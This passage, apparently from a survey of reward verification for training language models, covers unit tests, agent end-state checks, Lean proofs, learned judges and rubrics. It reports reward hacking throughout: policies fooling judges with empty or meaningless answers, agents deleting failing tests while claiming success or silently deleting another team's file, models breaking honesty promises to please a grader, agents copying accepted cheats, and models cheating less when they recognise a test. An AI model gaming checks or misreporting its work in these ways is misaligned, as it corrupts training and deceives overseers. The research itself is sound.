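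A designer could instead ask for a confidence q alongside the answer and reward calibration, meaning accurate confidence. A standard choice is to subtract the squared error (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is smallest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. Used alone, though, this reward is easy to exploit, because a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero incurs no penalty. Adding the ordinary score c fixes this. With honest confidence the average reward becomes p², so the policy does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting how probable it is.

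Penalties for wrong answers also make a checker's false negatives more harmful. Under a 0/1 score, a correct answer that the checker rejects earns the same as no answer, but with a penalty it earns less. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and the threshold is 90%, a policy that always answers correctly gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 9 points the other time, so it averages zero, the same as if it said "I don't know" to everything.

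## Scoring by execution: unit tests, agent end states and proof checkers

Two correct programs for the same task can share almost no lines, so comparing a response with a stored solution would reject most correct programs. Execution checkers run the response instead, and a pass is stronger evidence of correctness when the run covers more of the possible cases.

### What passing three tests shows

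A unit test calls a function with a fixed input and compares the output with an expected one. The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a program can earn full reward and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check for "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000. A policy writes a function that returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The function passes all three tests, but it is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

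If a program gives the wrong output on a fraction e of inputs, it passes n tests with randomly drawn inputs with probability

(1 − e)^n.

The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so e is 0.0075. Three random tests would miss the error 98% of the time, and even 100 random tests would miss it 47% of the time. A single test on 1900 would always catch it, so including awkward cases can matter more than running more tests.

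Some training systems reward the fraction of tests passed. A function that always returns "yes" would then receive two thirds of the reward without checking the year.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, showed how much sparse test suites had inflated models' scores. It expanded the tests for HumanEval about 80-fold, which according to Gupta and Joshi lowered measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. EvalPlus also extended the tests for MBPP, the benchmark on which Reflexion's self-written tests had passed many wrong programs.

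### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

Weak tests inflate benchmark scores, but they do not necessarily harm a model trained on them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question, the number of runs and the criterion for success before seeing any results.

Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 250 MBPP tasks under two reward conditions. One condition used the original MBPP tests, about 3 per task, and the other replaced them with the extra tests in EvalPlus, about 105 per task. Zhang trained with five random seeds per condition, for 400 steps each. Zhang then gave all the trained models 292 new problems from MBPP and HumanEval and scored their solutions with the extra tests.

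The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the new problems (90% confidence interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). Zhang set out to rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more, and the interval does so. However, training added only two or three points on MBPP and less than two on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.7 points would still be about a third of the benefit.

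About 15% of the rewarded responses passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. That is 8.8% of all responses, enough to explain the surplus reward. (The paper gives 8.8% as a share of the rewarded responses, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons outside the program, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, used inputs the task had ruled out or required a convention the task never mentioned. The share judged wrong was 68.8% under an earlier version of the audit rules and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. For two other small models, the final shares were 45% and 63%.

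The extra tests therefore produce false negatives too. The experiment compared a suite that accepts too many wrong solutions with one that also rejects too many correct ones, and the difference between them could be small partly because the two kinds of error did similar amounts of harm. However, the final scoring also used the extra tests, which should have favoured the models that trained on them.

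Before training, Zhang ran a small audit, drawing 16 programs per task from the model and recording what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted well where false positives would occur during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the 77 tasks where the audit had found at least one false positive, 45.9% of rewarded responses in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

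The average may hide some harm on tasks with leaks. On 47 new tasks of this kind, the models trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower. However, Zhang found this gap only after looking at the data, five tasks account for 60% of it, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

### Why the leak did not grow

Wrong programs that passed the tests made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Their share did not grow when training was twice as long, either.

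Part of the explanation is that GRPO gives the same advantage to a right program and a wrong one that passes. In a group of eight with two right programs, two wrong ones that pass and four that fail, all four passing programs get an advantage of +1 and the four failures get −1. The update can favour wrong programs alone only if every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

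Even then, no single mistake received all the reward. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang sampled them on 11 persistently leaky tasks and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common as after training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made rather than introducing new ones.

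Training was also short. The paper's counts imply about 32,000 responses across the five runs, so each task came up only about three times per run. That gives a policy little opportunity to learn a mistake that is rewarded on one task, such as the leap-year error, which brings no reward on a sorting problem. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, by contrast, listing the labels worked on every puzzle, and the gap between the two scores grew. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

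### Checking where an agent ended up

Agents change things outside the text they write, and a checker can inspect the result. Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an order. After the agent finishes, the checker reads the order's row in the database and compares the address with the expected one. It accepts any sequence of actions that leads to the right address and does not rely on the agent's report of success.

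An end-state check detects only problems in the parts of the state it inspects. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without reporting the deletion. A check on free space would have given it full marks. A checker could compare everything in the store with an expected final state, but it would then reject harmless differences and miss damage outside the store.

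The end state also doesn't show how the agent behaved along the way. The delivery address is the same whether or not the agent confirmed the customer's identity first. In some tasks the agent should refuse, so the expected final state is the same as the initial one. If 30 of 100 tasks are like this, an agent that does nothing scores 30%.

Another problem arises when the agent can edit the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent had to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. The code compiled, so a check that ran only the remaining tests could have passed. The study, by the research organisation Transluce, covered 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

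In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type, an agent edits a software project to fix a reported bug, and the checker runs tests on the edited project. A 2026 audit by Rajan, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that a patch known to be incorrect could pass on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The figure was at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym, a similar collection used for training. The audit deliberately searched for weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary passing patches are wrong. However, Zhang notes that the audit also examined 134 public submissions and found inflated pass rates on the vulnerable tasks.

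Adding tests does not reliably close these gaps. When language models wrote the extra tests, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch, so a training set repaired this way would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

Flaws like these recur across agent benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight patterns and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search a benchmark for these patterns. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start.

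### Checking one object completely

Execution checks are more reliable when the response is a single object and code can test every requirement on it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) gave models false mathematical statements and asked for counterexamples, which are objects that satisfy all of a statement's assumptions but not its conclusion. For example, 9 is a counterexample to "every odd number greater than 1 is prime". The checker can test every condition on the one object supplied, whereas a function must also be correct on inputs that nobody tried.

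The researchers collected 4,707 false statements in this way, mostly from undergraduate algebra. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a short Python checker for each statement, and each checker takes about 0.13 seconds to run. A human expert independently judged 177 responses and agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. The expert found no sign that a policy had learned to fool the checkers.

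With these checkers as the reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 30% to 50%. The success rate was the same whether the reward covered only the outcome or added partial credit for each satisfied assumption. On a separate test, however, the model trained with partial credit recognised 34% of true theorems, compared with 65% for the model trained on the outcome alone. Zouak and colleagues attribute the lower score to the partial credit, but the same reward also deducted 0.3 points whenever the model answered that no counterexample existed, which could have had a similar effect.

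Even when a checker is accurate, the reward may not use all of its results. As written, the outcome-only formula rewards any object that violates the conclusion, even if the object also violates an assumption. After training, 59% of that model's answers violated the conclusion, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. The two figures were equal before training.

### Proof checkers

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. A Lean proof that the leap-year function agrees with the calendar for all years would cover 1900, which a set of unit tests could miss. A proof checker also fixes the main weakness of matching final answers, because it rejects an invalid argument even if the conclusion is true.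 It needs no stored solution because it accepts any valid proof.

However, as Gupta and Joshi note, the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Somebody still has to write the calendar rule in Lean. If they define leap years as the years divisible by 4, the kernel will accept a proof that a function using this incorrect rule meets the specification.

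Mistranslation can make a problem impossible or trivial. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The identity (a − b) + b = a is then false for natural numbers, because the left side gives 5 when a is 3 and b is 5. No proof exists, so a policy gets a reward of 0 whatever it writes. Mistranslation can also produce a statement about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true whatever it concludes, and a one-line proof would earn the full reward.

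Real benchmarks contain both vacuous and unprovable statements. According to Gupta and Joshi, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof. Vacuous statements and loopholes in the software that passes a model's proof to Lean inflate scores, while unprovable statements lower them. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though a proof checker made the final decision.

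Translation is a smaller problem for a single famous theorem. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That month Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), noted the announcement of a Lean proof produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A mathematician can trust the result without following the argument, by checking that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and defines the zeta function correctly, and that the proof assumes nothing extra.

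Training a policy can require thousands of formal statements, often translated by a model, and nobody reads each one carefully. Lean's weak point as a reward is therefore the supply of correct statements. If the same mistake recurs in many statements, a policy could learn to exploit it.

### What exploitable tasks teach beyond the task

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like real attempts to solve the problem. On other coding tasks, a policy can raise its score by interfering with the tests or by tailoring its code to them. Several studies have examined whether a model that learns to do this also behaves worse in other settings.

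MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 on reward hacking in the company's production training environments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike the training tasks. A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the exploit, so that using it no longer goes against the instructions. Zhang points out that the worse behaviour depends on the exploit meaning cheating. Ordinary false positives lack that meaning, so a test suite that passes some incorrect solutions need not cause it.

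Other experiments also found that reward hacking can spread. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on minor examples of reward hacking later exploited tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited flawed task specifications.

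Exploitable tasks don't always lead to this result. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how reward hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect this is because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize reward hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

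#### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also come to care about the grader, meaning whatever assigns the score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that wants to do the task. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The grader and the leaders need opposite preferences because a model told only what the grader rewards might assume that everyone wants the same thing. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

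The models were two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

For a fair comparison between rates near the middle and rates near the extremes, the researchers use the difference in log-odds elsewhere in the paper:

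Δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b)),

where a and b are the rates under the two beliefs. Applied to the table, it gives 0.7 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. In 14 sets of coding tasks, where the conflicting preferences concerned harmless matters of style, the average pull of the grader also grew over training, while the pull of other authorities changed comparatively little.

The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, so the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. This result comes from unfinished models with implanted beliefs and does not show how the released o3 behaves. The method also shifted a GPT-OSS model trained to hack its rewards towards the grader's preference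 by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

#### Agents that copy a cheat

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

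After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record of shared work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A weak test can therefore affect agents that never trained on it.

### How often current models cheat

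In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

Cheating rates measured since then vary widely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from the same test that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

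| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

OpenAI's position changed recently. Højmark and colleagues note that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that the evaluator METR had tested with one of its standard agent setups.

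Small differences in the table mean little, because with 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The choice of scenarios matters even more. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are level in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different benchmark of tempting tasks and found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5.

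Some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. In one scenario, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weaker evidence of how often the model cheats when nothing in the task suggests a test.

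## Learned judges compared with hand-written checkers

A learned judge can score an answer such as "prices rose because demand exceeded supply" because it is a language model and can compare meanings instead of strings. A hand-written checker can't run that answer as code, and nobody can list every equally correct wording for it to match. But the judge also makes mistakes that string comparison cannot, such as accepting a response that contains no answer.

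### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

With a reference answer, a judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 human-labelled responses, half of them correct. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict on 95.8% with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. All but the smallest of the twelve judges compared did worse without the reference answer, by 6 to 19 percentage points.

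The question gives a learned judge context for comparing the response with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the response is "B", the judge needs the question's answer options to tell whether they match. The judge can be given the full response or only the extracted answer. The full response provides more information, but also more text that can mislead the judge.

The judge that Su and colleagues trained can return a probability instead. Its output is a single token, 1 or 0, and the reward is

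r = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)),

where P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the two tokens. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on exam questions from 48 subjects. It answered 22.6% of the test questions correctly with exact match as the reward, 25.0% with a learned judge's yes or no, and 30.3% with the probability the judge assigned to yes. A probability can separate responses that a yes or no would score the same, so fewer groups of responses have identical rewards, which provide no training signal in GRPO.

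Qwen2.5-72B, which graded this test, had also labelled the judge's training data, so the policy may have partly learned what that model accepts. With another training algorithm, the probability reward beat exact match by 3.7 points on the exam questions, but by only 1.0 point on mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on general ones.

### Written reasoning or a direct verdict

A generative judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly. Some papers call every language-model judge generative, even one that outputs a single word. Written reasoning can help a judge recognize that two different-looking answers are equivalent, for instance by converting 45° to π/4 step by step.

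Having a learned judge write out its reasoning costs more and doesn't always improve accuracy. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge about 6,000 responses. Without written reasoning, this cost $13.09 and 96.4% of the verdicts were right. With reasoning, it cost $20.15 and 97.0% were right. On a second set, drawn from benchmarks outside the judges' training data, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, from 96.2% to 95.9%.

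Chen and colleagues also trained xVerify, a family of discriminative judges with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 43,000 labelled responses. GPT-4o labelled each original response twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and any response whose two labels differed. The researchers then added variations that should not affect the verdict, such as Roman numerals in place of option letters, equivalent forms of a mathematical answer, and different wordings of the final sentence.

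On the researchers' own test set, the smallest xVerify model was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% for math-verify. Much of that gap comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which math-verify is not built for. On mathematics alone, the xVerify model was right 94.6% of the time and math-verify 86.7%.

Specialised judges also make errors. A different benchmark also named *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,989 university-level questions in mathematics and three sciences. Specialised judges were the most accurate but rejected more correct answers than general models, which accepted more incorrect ones. Given only the boxed answer, one xVerify model was right on 96.5% of the chemistry responses and 89.1% overall, but its scores in the four subjects imply only about 79% in mathematics. Judges' results also depended heavily on whether they received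 the boxed answer or the full response.

### A more accurate judge that made training worse

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of hand-written rules and learned judges in training. The paper first tests evaluators on a fixed set of responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

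Three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on responses from a strong reasoning model. Of the training sets, their recall was lowest on the hardest, Skywork-OR1, at 0.78 for a checker that mainly matches strings and 0.86 and 0.88 for two that parse LaTeX. Recall was even lower on general science questions, between 0.35 and 0.58.

Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. The result suggests that a rule-based checker rejects a larger share of correct answers as a policy improves, although they compared different models and did not follow one policy through training.

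They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems. In one run, math-verify alone assigned the reward. In the others, a judge reviewed whatever math-verify rejected. The judges included an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the same model fine-tuned for more accurate verdicts, and general-verifier, a generative judge that other researchers had trained. The table gives each judge's precision and recall on responses that math-verify had rejected, and the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 41.0% before training.

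| Evaluator | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Policy's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify alone | – | – | 55.0% |
| with the untuned judge | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| with the tuned judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |
| with general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% |

The untuned judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The tuned judge was better by both measures but added only 0.6 points. Even that figure overstates the gain, because each average comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

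To check the rewards, the researchers had GPT-4o score the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. This oracle score stayed close to the training reward in the runs with rules alone and with the untuned judge. With the tuned judge, the training reward jumped at around step 450, but the oracle score later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text, both of which the judge accepted.

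The pattern held on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy averaged 58.7% with rules alone, 60.6% with general-verifier added and 55.5% with the tuned judge. After training on general science questions, the corresponding scores on the GPQA-Diamond science test were 41.4%, 45.0% and 35.9%. The last was below the 36.4% the model scored before training.

#### Does a direct verdict protect the judge?

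In a further run on DeepScaleR, the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model as the judge. The gap between training reward and oracle score never exceeded 0.004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7% by step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the earlier runs. This is a single run, and it continued only about 100 steps past the point where the policy had begun to exploit the tuned judge.

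Huang, Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A generative judge writes text before deciding, and a misleading response can steer that text. Training a judge only to separate right from wrong may also teach it to ignore superficial features.

Researchers tested judges directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The main results show six of these kinds. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify model accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any one kind, while the tuned judge accepted between 10.6% and 35.0%. The tuned judge had been almost as easy to fool before tuning, when it accepted an average of 18% across the six kinds, compared with 22% afterwards. Tuning also made it less likely to accept gibberish.

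This does not explain why the policy exploited one judge and not the other. The researchers suggest that their policies were too weak to find the untuned judge's flaws. Since both runs began with the same policy, chance differences in what it tried may also have contributed.

### Judges that accept empty responses

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, discovered when a training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same phrase.

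The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses to the questions in five benchmarks. Every acceptance was a false positive.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
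| Su and colleagues' judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose models in this table are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The results give mixed support for direct verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the near-empty responses when it gave verdicts without written reasoning, and 50.9% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised the rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. A judge's training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it writes out its reasoning.

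Su and colleagues' judge learned from 160,000 responses that a policy had produced during reinforcement learning, including badly formatted ones. To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and labelled as wrong. The extra examples almost eliminated the false positives without reducing agreement with human judgments. The researchers did not use Master-RM to train a policy, so it is unknown how well it would resist a policy that learns to exploit its flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which judges hardened against known triggers still accepted newly discovered ones 9% to 31% of the time.

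Among the Qwen2.5 models used as judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and gave few false positives, while the larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion, accepted more near-empty responses. The reason has not been established.

Leaving out the question helped, lowering Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to assess those answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question only for mathematics.

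### How far accuracy carries over into training

Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B was right on 94.3% of Yan and colleagues' test set and agreed closely with people. Neither result showed that the model would accept near-empty responses, because the tests contained ordinary attempts at the questions.

Suppose judge A makes 60 errors on 1,000 ordinary responses and judge B makes 30, but B also accepts every blank response. If the test contains no blanks, B looks twice as good. In training, the policy may eventually submit a blank, and B gives it full marks. Blanks then become more frequent because they succeed on every question, while honest attempts often fail. If the policy ends up submitting only blanks, B is wrong every time, although B has not changed.

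This also explains why fine-tuning could improve Huang, Zeng and colleagues' judge on the fixed test without making it safe. They built its training data from a strong model's responses to 1,000 problems, so the judge had little chance to learn to reject nonsense. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models training as a continuous process and derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

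Accuracy on fixed data still helps rule out bad judges. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with judges of varying accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges that scored 81% or less on the benchmark made the policy worse than before training, while those that scored 92% or more improved it.

Above that level, a more accurate checker may improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than math-verify, but using it as the training reward instead improved results by only 0.8 points. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern for problems with short numerical answers.

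The reported accuracy also depends heavily on the test. The smallest xVerify model scored 96.9% on its developers' test but 82.5% on a test by Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Because 709 of these responses were wrong, an evaluator that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored only 72.6%, math-verify scored 76.0%, and the best judges reached 87.9%.

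### Combining rules with a learned score

TinyV has a judge review only the responses that the rules reject. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' fixed test, this approach raised recall by about 3 points over rules alone.

But this arrangement doesn't protect against nonsense, because the rules reject a meaningless answer and then pass it to the judge, which may accept it. The judge that collapsed in their experiments was used after math-verify in this way.

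Adding more judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes HERO, a method in which a hand-written rule takes precedence over a learned reward model. The reward model gives each response a graded score based on the question and the response alone. On its own, this model is unreliable. On 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, one cut-off accepted 92% of the correct responses but also 46% of the incorrect ones, while a stricter cut-off accepted 62% and 18%, respectively.

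HERO therefore lets the learned score adjust the reward only within a narrow band. For each question, it separates the responses that the rule accepts from those that it rejects, and rescales the learned scores in each set to run from 0 to 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

−α + 2αu if the rule rejects the response, and

1 − β + 2βu if the rule accepts it.

With α and β both at 0.05, responses that the rule rejects get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and responses that it accepts get between 0.95 and 1.05. A response that fools the reward model but fails the rule therefore can't outscore one that passes the rule. A correct response that the rule rejects still gets a low reward, but it may get more than the incorrect responses alongside it.

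Tao, Kulikov and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard to check by rule. The table shows average accuracy on two groups of tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2% on the first group and 47.1% on the second.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
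| | Rule alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model alone | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Rule alone | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every column, though its lead was small after training on hard-to-check problems, where the rule seldom accepts an answer. Training on easy-to-check problems gave better results even on the hard-to-check tests. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on one of the same tests, but they used different training problems and checkers.

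Most of the benefit seems to come from grading the responses that the rule rejects. On one hard-to-check test, a version with no graded scores reached 62.2% accuracy. From that baseline, grading only the accepted responses raised accuracy to 65.2%, grading only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4%, and grading both raised it to 73.2%.

The gate constrains the reward model less than it appears to when a whole group fails. Suppose the rule rejects all four responses to a question and their learned scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6. With α at 0.05, the rewards are −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and 0.05. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these small differences into advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The top response gets almost as large an advantage as a single correct answer among four would, solely because the reward model scored it highest. On questions that the policy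 always fails, the reward model alone therefore determines the advantages, and a policy could learn to exploit it there.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the learned scores vary more. In standard GRPO, the same division would cancel this factor out. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues nevertheless report that it added 3.8 points on hard-to-check problems, so either their version of the algorithm differs or the gain has another cause.

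### Scoring by rubric

Medical advice and essays have no single correct version to use as a reference answer. A common alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric can also list faults, and the response earns each fault's weight by avoiding it.

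Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug and its dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning side effects. A response that names the drug and mentions side effects but omits the dose should score 0.2. If the judge overlooks the missing dose, the response scores 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such errors develop during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

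Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited the response on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, so the rates among unmet criteria must be higher.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth under the weak judge on medical questions.

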